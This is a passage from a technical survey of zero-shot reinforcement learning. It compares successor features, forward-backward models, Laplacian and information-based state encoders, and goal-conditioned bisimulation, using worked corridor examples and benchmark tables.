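Bagatella and colleagues also tested whether the state encoder was useful for ordinary learning on a new reward. For each control environment, they picked the image-based task on which zero-shot agents fell furthest behind an agent trained online. They then continued training the zero-shot policy with access to the reward. This took far less data than training from scratch and reached the same final performance. Training often succeeded even with the encoder frozen, so in those cases the encoder's output already contained the information needed for the new reward.

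Zheng and colleagues obtained much lower scores when they reimplemented the methods from scratch and shared settings between them wherever possible. TD-JEPA scored 316 on Walker and 185 on Cheetah, against 785 and 689 in the original paper. FB fell from 812 to 400 on Walker and from 673 to 271 on Cheetah, which left it ahead of TD-JEPA in both environments. TD-JEPA stayed ahead on Quadruped, by 461 to 246. Because a method's score can fall by more than half between two implementations, the 13-point gap between TD-JEPA and FB on control from state variables is weak evidence that one objective is better than the other.

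## Which reward functions a limited set of features can serve

By the span theorem, an agent with exact successor features acts optimally for every reward that is a weighted sum of its features. Fifty features cover a 50-dimensional family of rewards, but the full set of rewards in an environment with a million states has a million dimensions. The theorem does not cover the other rewards, and the agent can be optimal for some of them and fail completely on others, depending on the features.

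### Two features on a ring

Touati and colleagues give an example in which two features go a long way. There are n states in a circle, and each action moves the agent to one of the two neighbours. With a separate feature for each possible goal, the agent would need n features. These two are enough:

φ(s) = ( cos(2πs/n), sin(2πs/n) ).

For a goal g, the regression returns a vector z that points in the direction of φ(g). Up to a positive factor, the agent then maximises the reward

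φ(s)ᵀφ(g) = cos( 2π(s − g)/n ).

This reward is positive over about half the ring, so it differs from the goal reward. But it is highest at g and falls steadily on both sides, so its best policy is the same as the goal reward's: take the shorter way to g and stay as close as possible. On a 100 × 100 grid that wraps round at its edges, four such features are enough for an agent to reach any of the 10,000 cells.

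Features that describe the state completely can still fail to represent a reward for reaching a particular place. In a simulated maze, Touati and colleagues found that agents using successor features built on several standard encoders failed to reach goals. They explain that the agent's coordinates x and y already described the state well, so the encoders added nothing. A weighted sum ax + by is never highest at a point in the middle of a room, so it cannot represent a goal there.

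The ten states of the corridor with the light form a ring. In order, they are cell 1 on green, 2 on red, 3 on green, 4 on red, 5 on green, 5 on red, 4 on green, 3 on red, 2 on green and 1 on red. Because the states form a ring, two features let the agent reach any cell on either colour.

### What two features miss

Cell 1 on green and cell 5 on red are opposite each other on this ring. If both give a reward of 1, their feature vectors point in opposite directions and cancel, so z is zero. The agent then predicts a value of zero for every action and has no reason to prefer one. The same happens if the reward is a wave of higher frequency, such as cos(4πs/n), which rises and falls twice around the ring, because such a wave is uncorrelated with both features. Adding cos(4πs/n) and sin(4πs/n) to the features solves the problem for the two opposite goals, because the projected reward then peaks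 at both. But three equally spaced goals on a ring of twelve states would still project to zero.

The light reward is +1 in cell 5 on green and −1 in the next state on the ring, cell 5 on red. Its projection onto the two features is a smooth wave that peaks at cell 3 on green. An agent that starts in cell 5 on green therefore moves to cell 3, stays near it and earns nothing, while the best policy earns 4.74.

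The two features can still produce a good policy for this task. If z points halfway between cell 4 on red and cell 5 on green, the agent alternates between those two states. This policy is optimal from nine of the ten starting states and less than 0.1 below optimal from the tenth. The failure comes from the regression, which gives a different z.

### Why long-run visits compress better than single steps

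A method can find features by compressing a table of the environment's dynamics, either the one-step transition matrix P or the successor measure. Touati and colleagues prove that if P could be written exactly as a product of two matrices with inner dimension d, d features would give optimal policies for every reward. They note that this is rarely possible. In a physical system with short time steps, the state barely changes in one step, so P is close to the identity matrix. The identity matrix leaves every pattern over the states unchanged, so no small set of patterns stands out.

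Over many steps, rapid variations average out sooner than slow ones, and in the long run the agent's position no longer depends on where it started. Suppose an agent on a ring of 100 states chooses each move by tossing a coin. One step multiplies a wave that repeats k times around the ring by cos(2πk/100), which is 0.998 for k = 1, 0.992 for k = 2 and 0.951 for k = 5. With γ close to 1, the successor measure multiplies the same waves by about 506, 126 and 19. These last factors fall roughly as 1/k², so a few slow waves account for most of the table. Touati and colleagues suggest that this may be why features from the successor measure worked better than features from P in their experiments.

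### Laplacian eigenfunctions

The graph Laplacian of a policy is the identity matrix minus its transition matrix, which is first averaged with the transition matrix for time running backwards. Its eigenfunctions are the patterns that it only rescales, and those with the smallest eigenvalues vary least between neighbouring states. For the coin-tossing agent on a ring, they are a constant, then the cosine and sine above, then the waves of higher frequency. An encoder can learn them from pairs of consecutive states, without actions or rewards, by minimising

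E ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖² + λ ‖ E[φ(s) φ(s)ᵀ] − I ‖².

The first term pulls neighbouring states together, and the second is the penalty that RLDP uses to keep features from becoming alike.

These features suit rewards that change gradually from state to state. Chandrasekar and Machado (2026), in *The Laplacian Keyboard*, prove that if an agent replaces a reward r by its projection onto the first k eigenfunctions, no optimal value changes by more than

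‖r‖_G / ( (1 − γ) √λ_{k+1} ).

Here ‖r‖_G measures how much the reward differs between neighbouring states, and λ_{k+1} is the smallest eigenvalue left out. For a single goal on the ten-state ring, with γ = 0.9 and the constant, cosine and sine as features, the bound is 12, although no value for this goal exceeds 5.26. The policy is still optimal, because a projection can badly distort the values without changing which action is best.

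With 50 features, Laplacian eigenfunctions roughly matched forward-backward representations (FB) on simulated robots, scoring 591 against 622 on Cheetah, 597 against 612 on Quadruped and 588 against 484 on Walker. Adding features stopped helping somewhere between 20 and 50, though higher scores were possible, since agents trained from scratch on each task did substantially better. Chandrasekar and Machado explain that extra features make both the encoder and the successor features harder to learn. On Quadruped, a single feature that follows the height of the torso gave the best score.

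### The best features for random rewards

Smoothness is a plausible criterion, but it does not follow directly from how well the agent performs later. Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, derives the best features from performance itself, for three families of random rewards:

- white noise, where every state–action pair has its own independent reward
- a single goal in a random place
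- scattered rewards, where a random number of places have rewards of random size and sign.

The derivation assumes that the agent stays close to a reference policy, such as the one that collected the log. The agent pays a penalty for departing from that policy, and the penalty's weight T is large. Its gain over the reference policy is then approximately

( ‖A‖² − ‖A − Â‖² ) / ( 2T(1 − γ) ),

where A is the advantage of each action under the reference policy, Â is the agent's estimate of it, and ‖·‖² is the average square over the log. The error in this formula shrinks as 1/T².

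An agent with successor features computes Â from the projected reward, so it gains most when the projection keeps the parts of the reward that make actions differ in value. Ollivier proves that the best d features are the d uncorrelated reward functions with the largest advantages relative to their size. White noise, random goals and scattered rewards all have the same best features, because the expected gain depends only on the average product of the rewards at each pair of states. These averages are the same for white noise and random goals. Scattered rewards only rescale them and add a constant, which doesn't change the best features because a constant reward gives no action an advantage.

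The ten-state ring shows what this criterion selects. For each wave, the table gives the factors by which one step and the successor measure multiply it under a coin-tossing policy with γ = 0.9, and the size of its advantage when the wave is the reward.

| Frequency | One step | Successor measure | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | 1.00 | 10.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 2.98 | 2.16 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 1.32 |
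| 3 | −0.31 | −0.24 | 0.74 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.47 | 0.34 |
| 5 (the light's colour) | −1.00 | −0.53 | 0 |

The wave of frequency 5 changes sign at every state, so it represents the light's colour. In the one-step matrix it is as prominent as the constant, so compressing that matrix would keep the colour before anything about the agent's position. In the successor measure, its factor is about a twentieth of the constant's. Its advantage is zero because no action affects the colour, so Ollivier's criterion ranks it last, together with the constant. The ranking also depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0, frequencies 2 and 3 have larger advantages than frequency 1, because an agent that only looks one step ahead needs to compare neighbouring states.

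Let Δ = I − γP, where P is the reference policy's transition matrix. Its inverse, Δ⁻¹, is the table of discounted visits, counting the starting state. If transitions are deterministic and γ is close to 1, the best features are the top eigenfunctions of the sum of Δ⁻¹ and its time-reversed version. Laplacian eigenfunctions come from adding Δ to its time-reversed version first, then inverting the sum. FB factors Δ⁻¹ into F and B without adding a time-reversed version, and uses B as the features. On the ring the results agree, because the agent is equally likely to move either way. In general they differ, for example whenever the state includes speed, since a moving car can't return to its previous state in one step. Ollivier suggests that FB and Laplacian features did well in earlier experiments because they come closest to the optimum.

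The result applies only near the reference policy, and Ollivier gives no algorithm for learning these features. Good features can't be identified by how well the predicted values satisfy the one-step consistency equation that Q-learning uses. Ollivier proves that the squared error in that equation, averaged over white-noise or goal rewards, depends only on the number of independent features.

A companion paper, Ollivier's *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (2025), drops the reference policy and gives algorithms that train features for the average return on random rewards. The algorithm for white noise draws a random z, improves the policy for the reward φ(s)ᵀz, estimates which states that policy visits, and changes φ to raise φ(s)ᵀz in those states. The paper also proves that for white noise, the best use of z is to act optimally for the projected reward, because the part of the reward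 that the features miss averages to zero once z is known. This does not hold in general for other reward families. If every task were a single goal, for example, z could identify the goal exactly, and the agent should then go there regardless of the projected reward. Ollivier also warns that training only on dense random rewards can produce narrow features, and recommends mixing in sparse ones.

### What a low-dimensional forward-backward model loses

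An exact FB model needs at least as many dimensions as there are state–action pairs because, as Zheng and colleagues show, the table of predicted visits is invertible. This means we can work out the reward from the values of all state–action pairs under one policy. A product FᵀB with fewer dimensions compresses each reward into fewer numbers than there are state–action pairs, so we can't recover every reward from the values it gives.

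Some non-zero rewards must then have z = 0, as the two opposite goals do on the ring. The model predicts a value of zero for these rewards, whatever their size, so multiplying the reward by 1,000 multiplies the error by 1,000. Zheng and colleagues conclude that errors in predicted optimal values can be arbitrarily large. The size of these errors doesn't measure the loss in behaviour, because scaling a reward doesn't change its best policy. With z = 0, however, the model gives no guidance on how to act.

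Whether FB converges is an open question. Zheng and colleagues point out that it has many exact solutions, since rotating F and B together leaves their product unchanged. Their variant, one-step FB, learns the visits of a fixed policy, the one that collected the log. Unlike in FB, F does not take z as an input, and the next action in the loss comes from the log instead of from the policy being learned. A policy then learns to maximise F(s, a)ᵀz for random vectors z. On the three-state process where FB's error levelled off, the errors of one-step FB fell to 10⁻⁷ or less within 40,000 training steps. However, each method was compared with its own target, and a fixed policy is an easier target.

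The drawback of this simplification is that the agent chooses its next action as if it would follow the logging policy afterwards, so it improves on that policy only once. For example, the corridor without the light could give a reward of 1 for each visit to cell 5 and −2 for each entry into cell 4. If the log comes from a coin-tossing agent, the exact value of moving right from cell 3 is −3.54 and the value of moving left is −1.67, because that agent would keep wandering back into cell 4. The one-step agent therefore goes left and ends up at the wall with no reward, although walking to cell 5 and staying there is worth 7.

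One-step FB did better than FB in eight of the ten domains that Zheng and colleagues tested. The scores below are average returns for the four robots and percentages of goals reached for the other six domains.

| Domain | FB | One-step FB |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | 400 | 379 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 |
| Quadruped | 246 | 645 |
| Jaco robot arm | 10 | 22 |
| Large maze | 25 | 30 |
| Teleport maze | 16 | 11 |
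| Single cube | 2 | 3 |
| Scene with several objects | 6 | 8 |
| Single cube, from images | 12 | 14 |
| Scene, from images | 13 | 16 |

Zheng and colleagues report an average gain of 24%, although the mean of the ten ratios in the table is about 1.4. Much of the gain comes from Quadruped and the robot arm, and the differences on the cube and scene tasks are within the variation between training runs. On the versions of these tasks without images, Hilbert representations reached 30% of goals with the single cube and 19% in the scene. One-step FB performed best on Quadruped and Cheetah, so one step of policy improvement over the logging policy was enough to be competitive there.

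### Beyond linear task codes

FB and successor features both compute z as a linear function of the reward, which limits the rewards they serve exactly to a flat, d-dimensional set. Cetin, Touati and Ollivier (2024), in *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting*, remove this limit by computing z in blocks:

z₁ = E[ r(s) B₁(s) ], then z₂ = E[ r(s) B₂(s, z₁) ], and so on.

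If z₁ indicates that the rewards are in the top left corner of a room, B₂ can provide finer features for that corner. On the ring, B₂ could switch to waves of frequency 2 whenever z₁ is zero, which would separate the two opposite goals. Cetin and colleagues prove that an exact model of this kind still gives an optimal policy for every reward, and that two blocks are enough to represent any mapping from rewards to task vectors.

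The gains in their experiments were modest. On a robot arm that had to reach precise positions, the new features raised the score by about 15%, while a better way of training the policy on logged data had already more than doubled it. On simulated walking robots, the features helped slightly with tasks that had not contributed to the log, except on the humanoid, where they made no improvement. Cetin and colleagues conclude that linear codes may not be what limits performance in these environments, and suggest that poor exploration in the logs may matter more. They describe an approach by Frans and colleagues that trains an encoder on samples from random reward functions. This also avoids linear codes, but it chooses features without using the environment's dynamics.

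*Sparse-TD-JEPA* keeps the linear regression and changes the features. It penalises the absolute size of the task encoder's outputs, so that fewer of them encode information about a given reward. Without the penalty, the predicted reward is less concentrated near the goal. The paper reports consistent gains over the method it extends.

Chandrasekar and Machado keep the features and change how the agent uses them. Their agent learns a second policy that picks a new z every five steps, so it can combine behaviours that no single z produces. On the ring, it could also find, by trial and error, the z that serves the light reward. This takes 200,000 steps of practice on each new task, so the method is no longer zero-shot. With 50 features, the practice raised the average score by 72% on Walker and 26% on Quadruped, but did not raise it on Cheetah. Across the three environments, the agent earned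 between 1.3 times (Cheetah) and 3.5 times (Quadruped) as much during those steps as an ordinary agent learning from scratch. On some tasks it finished below the zero-shot policy, even though it could have chosen the zero-shot z. When Cheetah had to walk backwards, it scored 20% lower. Chandrasekar and Machado attribute this to insufficient exploration and suggest starting the search from the z that the regression returns.

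## What a representation must keep to serve every reward function

An agent practising a new task can find a better z, but it can't recover state information that a frozen encoder has dropped. Rakelly and colleagues asked which training objectives guarantee a representation that is Q\*-sufficient for every reward function, so that an engineer could train the encoder without knowing the reward.

### Three information objectives

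Their analysis uses mutual information,

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

H(X) is the entropy of X, our uncertainty about X in bits, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once we know Y. If red and green are equally likely, the light in the corridor has an entropy of 1 bit. Its current colour determines the next, so the current and next colours share 1 bit of mutual information.

Write Z_t for the code at step t and A_t for the action. The objectives are:

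- forward information, I(Z_{t+1}; Z_t, A_t), which is how much the current code and action reveal about the next code
- state-only information, I(Z_{t+k}; Z_t), which is how much the current code alone reveals about a later code
- inverse information, I(A_t; Z_{t+k} | Z_t), which is how much a later code adds to what the current code reveals about the action.

The table gives their values in bits, for k = 1, when an agent moves through the corridor by coin toss.

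| Code | Forward | State-only | Inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten states | 3.32 | 2.32 | 1 |
| Cell only | 2.32 | 1.32 | 1 |
| Cell number modulo 3 | 1.12 | 0.12 | 1 |
| Colour only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Same code everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three codes have equally high inverse information, but the modulo-3 code fails on the cell-3 reward. Only the full state maximises forward information, which equals H(Z_{t+1}) − H(Z_{t+1} | Z_t, A_t). The latent prediction loss corresponds only to the second term, which is zero for the cell-only code and the constant code. The first term grows with every distinction the code makes, so dropping the colour lowers it by 1 bit.

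### Why forward information is enough

Rakelly and colleagues assume that the data-collecting policy visits every state and tries every action, that training finds the exact maximum of the objective, and that the reward depends only on the state. An objective that fails under these ideal conditions will also fail under more realistic ones.

They prove that forward information is sufficient for every such reward. The full state is a code, and no other code can reveal more about the next state, so the highest possible forward information is I(S_{t+1}; S_t, A_t), where S_t is the full state at step t. If a code reaches this maximum, then once we know the code and the action, learning the full state doesn't improve our prediction of the next state. Later rewards depend on the present only through the next state, so learning the full state doesn't improve our prediction of the return either. Two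 states with the same code must then have the same expected return after each action. This is true for any reward and any later policy, including the best one, so the two states have the same Q\*.

A code can reach the maximum and still drop noise that changes independently at every step. If the light took a random colour each time, the current colour would not help predict the next, and a reward for being in cell 5 on green would not require the agent to see the colour. Rakelly and colleagues note an exception for rewards that depend on the action as well as the state. If the agent earned 1 for pressing a button that matched the current colour, a code without the colour would fail.

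### Where the other two objectives fail

Rakelly and colleagues' counterexample for state-only information has four states. They describe it as a car that reaches a city by turning left and then right, or right and then left. A code merges the two junctions reached after the first turn. If the logged driver turns at random, both junctions lead to the same places equally often. Merging them lowers the entropy of the code and the uncertainty about the next code by the same amount, so the objective stays at its maximum. But the car must turn right at one junction and left at the other, and in the merged state either turn seems to lead to the city half the time. Value iteration, which computes the best values from known transitions, earns a return of 0.5 with this code and 1.0 with the full state.

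In the counterexample for inverse information, a car approaches a traffic light and can stop or go. A representation that gives the approach the same code on red and on green still maximises the objective, because the action is easy to work out from the codes before and after it. But the driver can't tell whether to stop or go, so the return is again 0.5 instead of 1.0.

Although the reward depends on the light, Rakelly and colleagues prove that making the code also predict the reward doesn't help. Both approach states have the same immediate reward, and the rewards differ only after the driver acts. A bisimulation encoder would separate the two states, because it compares where each action leads as well as the current reward.

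### The catcher experiments

Rakelly and colleagues tested whether this matters for neural networks using a video game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. The agent is rewarded for a catch and penalised for a miss. It controls the paddle but not the fruit, so an inverse-information code may omit the fruit. In a second version, catcher-grip, the paddle has a gripper that must be open to catch the fruit. A single action sets the gripper, so its current state does not help predict its later state unless we know the action, and a state-only code may omit the gripper.

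Each encoder trained on the 50,000 random transitions and then stayed frozen while an agent learned the game. A separate decoder predicted each object's position from the code. The table shows its errors, including on versions of the games with ten coloured circles in the background, redrawn at random at every step.

| Game | Background | Objective | Paddle | Fruit | Gripper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
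| Catcher | Plain | Forward | 0.10 | 0.10 | |
| Catcher | Plain | Inverse | 0.15 | 0.37 | |
| Catcher | Circles | Forward | 0.13 | 0.14 | |
| Catcher | Circles | Inverse | 0.15 | 0.47 | |
| Catcher-grip | Plain | Forward | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Catcher-grip | Plain | State-only | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Catcher-grip | Circles | Forward | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Catcher-grip | Circles | State-only | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

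Each insufficient code left out the object that the theory predicted it would. The state-only code held almost no information about the gripper, so its agent could at best move under the fruit and open or close the gripper at random. The forward code encoded the gripper only roughly, but that was enough for its agent to do well. Agents using the inverse code learned more slowly and finished with lower returns. Adding circles to the images widened the gap, and agents that learned directly from those images made no progress.

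Rakelly and colleagues also penalised the total information in the inverse encoder's code as heavily as they could without making its action predictions worse. Without this penalty, the encoder might have kept the fruit by accident. The state-only encoder lost the gripper even without such a penalty. In the published version of their paper, they therefore conclude only that insufficient objectives can harm an agent.

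In a further test, they trained a network to output the correct Q\* directly from each code, which avoids the difficulties of Q-learning. The average error was about the same for sufficient and insufficient codes, but the insufficient codes gave worse policies. They suggest that small errors in a few states can change the agent's behaviour a lot. This makes average value error an unreliable test of a representation.

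Forward information has the opposite weakness, since it retains everything that is predictable, whether or not a task needs it. The forward representation still worked when the circles bounced around the screen, which made them predictable, but Rakelly and colleagues warn that a more complex moving background could use up the encoder's capacity.

### Bisimulation over states and goals

Ordinary bisimulation discards more information, but the resulting representation serves only one reward function. Hansen-Estruch, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tried to remove this restriction in *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* by applying bisimulation to state-goal pairs. The reward is 1 when a step enters the goal and 0 otherwise. Two pairs are equivalent if they meet the usual conditions on rewards and transitions, so closing a red drawer and closing a blue one can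 be equivalent tasks.

The method has two encoders. The paired encoder φ takes a state and a goal, and trains on the loss

( ‖φ(s, g) − φ(t, h)‖₁ − |r − r̃| − γ ‖φ̄(s′, g) − φ̄(t′, h)‖₂ )²

for two logged transitions, from s to s′ with goal g and from t to t′ with goal h, whose rewards are r and r̃. This is the same kind of loss as in Deep Bisimulation for Control, without the learned model of the next code. The single-state encoder ψ then trains on

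‖ ( φ̄(s, g) − φ̄(g, g) ) − ( ψ(g) − ψ(s) ) ‖²,

so that the step from ψ(s) to ψ(g) represents the task of getting from s to g. In both losses the bars mark terms that act as constants. An agent can then take a task from one scene and apply it in another by adding the example's φ to the ψ of its own state.

Hansen-Estruch and colleagues state that if every state can be a goal, ψ is sufficient to learn the best policy for any reward that depends only on the state. They argue that the best policy for such a reward consists of reaching a series of particular states. There is a simpler reason if ψ fits its loss exactly. Suppose two different states s and t had the same ψ. Then ψ(t) − ψ(s) would be zero, so φ(s, t) would equal φ(t, t), and going from s to t would be the same task as already being at t, which is impossible. Exact fit therefore gives every state its own code, which makes ψ sufficient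 for any task.

An exact fit isn't always possible, though. The loss for φ approximates a distance under the agent's own policy. The trips from cell 2 to cell 4 and from cell 4 to cell 2 are equivalent under that distance, because the corridor is symmetric and both take two steps. They therefore get the same φ, but ψ(4) − ψ(2) and ψ(2) − ψ(4) point in opposite directions, so they can't both match that φ. If episodes end at the goal and every trip is equally common in the data, the ψ with the lowest loss gives all five cells the same code. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that the number of steps a task takes largely determines how similar it looks to other tasks.

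The method still worked well on simulated robot arms. In one environment, the arm had to move a drawer to a target position. In a second, it had to either do that or press a button that moves another drawer. All methods trained on 50,000 transitions from a noisy expert and were tested on new arrangements of objects. In the analogy test, the agent saw an example of the task in a different scene instead of its own goal. The table gives success rates averaged over five seeds.

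| Method | Drawer | Drawer, video background | Button and drawer | Button and drawer, video background | Analogy | Analogy, video background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-conditioned bisimulation | 53% | 45% | 44% | 32% | 40% | 30% |
| Paired encoder only | 27% | 26% | 36% | 26% | – | – |
| Image reconstruction | 46% | 26% | 52% | 12% | 28% | 11% |
| Raw images | 48% | 26% | 12% | 14% | 13% | 12% |

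Goal-conditioned bisimulation did best in every column except one, where image reconstruction beat it. Its lead was largest when videos played in the background. Training ψ as well as φ clearly helped, which suggests that the symmetry problem is less severe in real data than in the worst case. But every task was to reach a goal, so these experiments don't test the claim about arbitrary rewards.

### Which states a universal code can merge

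A short calculation shows exactly which states a code can merge if it has to be Q\*-sufficient for every reward. Let W(s′) = r(s′) + γ V\*(s′), the total worth of entering s′. Then Q\*(s, a) is the average of W over the states that action a can lead to. Any function W can arise from some reward: take V(s) to be the highest such average over the actions available in s, and set r = W − γV. In particular, there is a reward for which W is 1 in one chosen state s′ and 0 everywhere else, and for this reward

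Q\*(s, a) = P(s′ | s, a).

Two states with the same code must therefore have the same transition probabilities for every action. States with identical transitions can also share a code, because they have the same Q\* for every reward. Bisimulation is more permissive, since it only requires the two states to lead to equivalent states rather than the same ones.

No two states in the corridor pass this test, so a universal code must distinguish all ten. If the light took a random colour at every step, the red and green states in the same cell would pass, and five codes would be enough.

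The test also settles a question that Rakelly and colleagues left open in their published paper. In an early version, they had conjectured that no universally sufficient code holds less information than the smallest one that maximises forward information. A world with three states shows that the conjecture is false if rewards count from the next state onwards, as they do in the proof. The states are a hall and two rooms, A and B. Moving left from the hall leads to A, moving right leads to B, and any move from either room leads back to the hall. The agent collects the reward for a room on entering it, and after that its prospects are the same in both rooms, so a code that merges the rooms is sufficient for every reward. For an agent that moves at random, however, this code has 1 bit of forward information and the full state has 1.5. An encoder that maximises forward information therefore has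 to keep the rooms apart, although no reward requires it.

Goal-reaching usually rules out even this merger, because most goal-conditioned methods count an agent already in room A as having reached it, while an agent in room B still needs two steps. Merging states then requires restricting the goals, as Park and colleagues do when they treat all observations of the same underlying state as one goal.

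### What a policy reveals about the transitions

The calculation above recovers the transition probabilities from exact action values. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that a sufficiently capable policy also determines them, although it gives only actions, not values.

A basic goal is to be in a chosen set of states or take a chosen action now, at the next step, or eventually. A sequence of n basic goals has depth n, and an agent achieves a composite goal by completing any one of a given set of sequences. An agent has failure rate δ at depth n if, for every composite goal whose sequences have depth at most n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The environment must be finite and fully observed, with fixed transition probabilities, at least two actions, and a way to get from any state to any other.

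In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose the corridor's floor is slippery, and moving right from cell 3 reaches cell 4 with an unknown probability p. To win the first bet, the agent must begin by moving left, and then at most k of its next ten moves right from cell 3 must reach cell 4. To win the second, it must begin by moving right, and then more than k of those ten moves must succeed. The agent can't influence the slips, so a good agent picks the bet it is more likely to win, and its first move shows which one it picked. If p = 0.8, the best agent picks the second bet for every k up to 7 and the first bet from k = 8. Dividing this switching point, 8, by the ten attempts gives an estimate of 0.8 for p.

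For an agent with failure rate δ at depth n, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ( (n − 1)(1 − δ) ) ),

where P is the true probability. With P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, this is 0.19 at depth 11 and 0.06 at depth 101. In the ordinary corridor every P is 0 or 1, so the error is zero from depth 2 onwards for any δ below 1. When transitions are rare, the error can be large compared with P, so a limited agent may know little about them. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that is optimal only for goals reached at the very next step need not contain any information about the transition probabilities.

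Tests of the procedure used random processes with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely on some goals, so the bound guaranteed nothing, but the recovered transitions still had a low average error. This error fell as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise, if δ is below one half. Above that, an agent could toss a coin to choose between the two bets and reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough for deterministic agents, and that the error then shrinks roughly as (log n)/n instead of 1/√n.

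The theorem is about the whole policy, including everything stored in the network's weights, so it doesn't require the state code to be detailed. Its extension to partly observed environments holds even if all states look the same to the agent, in which case any encoder would give them the same code. The goals still refer to the true states, so the agent needs to know the probabilities to choose its first move, but afterwards it can move at random until it succeeds, because there is no time limit. Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if delay were penalised, as it is with a discount factor, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the discounted rewards used in most experiments.

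How much the policy has to contain also depends on the range of goals. If all the goals refer only to cells, the theorem applies to the five cells as a separate environment, and the policy doesn't need to contain any information about the light.

### Universality and compression

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the same trade-off for learned models. A model is value equivalent to the true environment, for a chosen set of policies and value functions, if both give the same one-step updates to those functions under those policies. A model of the corridor that tracks only the cell is value equivalent for all functions of the cell, but not once the set includes a function that depends on the colour. Adding policies or functions leaves fewer acceptable models, until only the true one remains.

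An engineer who can't restrict the rewards can still gain some compression by accepting small errors. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that merging states with similar action values, rewards or transitions can preserve near-optimal policies and compress more than exact merging. Suppose the corridor's light keeps its colour with probability 0.51 at each step. Red and green states in the same cell then have slightly different transitions, so no exact universal code can merge them. But if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the two states' action values differ by at most 0.2 under any reward function, out of a possible 10. Keeping the colour would add only about 0.0003 bits to the forward information, so an encoder with limited capacity would probably drop it.

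## Side-by-side tests on reward functions not used in training

Proofs about universal codes assume that training finds the exact optimum and that the log covers every state and action. Neither assumption holds for a neural network trained on a fixed log, so ranking methods in practice requires experiments that give every method the same logs and unseen rewards.

### Eleven methods on thirteen tasks

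Touati and colleagues ran the first broad comparison of this kind. They tested forward-backward representations (FB) and ten versions of successor features, each with a different way of obtaining the state features. The 13 tasks were a maze with 20 goals and four tasks, such as running or jumping, for each of three simulated robots (Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped). Each method trained without rewards on logs from three exploration algorithms (RND, APS and Proto), with ten random seeds. The agent then received 10,000 states labelled with the new reward, or only the goal in the maze, and had to act immediately.

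Each score is a percentage of the score that TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, achieved after training on the same logged data with the task's reward. FB averaged 81% and Laplacian features 74%, and they were the only two methods that consistently did well. The table marks the environments where each method performed well.

| Features | What the encoder learns | Maze | Walker | Cheetah |
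|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB | Visits under many policies | yes | yes | yes |
| Laplacian | Slowly varying patterns | yes | yes | yes |
| Low-rank successor measure | Visits under the logging policy | – | yes | yes |
| Inverse dynamics | The action between two states | – | yes | yes |
| Forward model | The next state, given the action | – | yes | yes |
| Low-rank transitions | One-step transition probabilities | yes | – | – |
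| Autoencoder, contrastive, latent prediction, APS, random | Various | – | – | – |

Quadruped is missing from the table because many methods did well there, including random features from an untrained network. On the Proto log, even TD3 did badly on Quadruped, so reaching a high percentage of TD3's score there is weak evidence that a method works well.

The action-focused encoders did well on two robots but failed in the maze, where a weighted sum of the coordinates x and y can't peak at a goal inside a room. Suppose the coordinates run from −1 to 1, the logged states are spread evenly, and the goal is at (0.5, 0.25). The regression turns this goal into the reward 0.5x + 0.25y, up to a positive factor. That reward is highest in the corner (1, 1), so the agent goes past the goal to the corner and stays there. For a goal in the exact centre, both weights are zero, so the agent has no preference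 between states.

An agent that trained a new policy on (x, y) could learn to reach any goal, but a zero-shot agent has only learned policies for weighted sums of its features. In an open room, adding x² + y² as a third feature would be enough for the zero-shot agent to reach any goal, because minus the squared distance to a goal is a weighted sum of the three features plus a constant. The weights follow directly from the goal's coordinates. Two codes can therefore hold the same information about the state but support very different sets of rewards.

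### Small logs and missing actions

The exploration logs in that benchmark are large and varied. Jeen's doctoral thesis, *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2024), tests smaller or less varied logs. In a point-mass maze, FB's predicted values, which depend partly on guesses about actions missing from the log, rose as the log became smaller and less varied, although the agent's returns were low. In another test, Jeen deleted every leftward action from a log and tested whether the agent could reach two targets. FB overestimated the value of the missing actions and reached neither target. VC-FB, a variant that lowers the predicted value of actions absent from the log, reached both.

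Jeen found that VC-FB and a similar variant, MC-FB, which penalises predicted visits instead of values, outperformed FB overall, and that their advantage grew as the log shrank. Models that trained on a poor log of 100,000 random transitions and then continued on a full exploration log did no better than models that started from scratch on the full log.

*Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues, 2025) found that these penalties fix only part of the problem. Visits can't be negative, but both FB and MC-FB made many negative predictions and some enormous ones. The paper's method, BREEZE, uses the expectile loss to estimate the value of the next state from logged actions only. Its policy imitates logged actions, giving more weight to the better ones, and its networks are larger and use attention. The table gives scores on full RND logs and on 100,000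 transitions drawn at random from them. Jaco is a robot arm.

| Robot | Log | FB | VC-FB | MC-FB | BREEZE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | Full | 661 | 653 | 659 | 693 |
| Walker | 100,000 | 264 | 350 | 287 | 525 |
| Quadruped | Full | 671 | 609 | 684 | 725 |
| Quadruped | 100,000 | 176 | 233 | 123 | 474 |
| Jaco | Full | 32 | 46 | 41 | 84 |
| Jaco | 100,000 | 7 | 9 | 13 | 36 |

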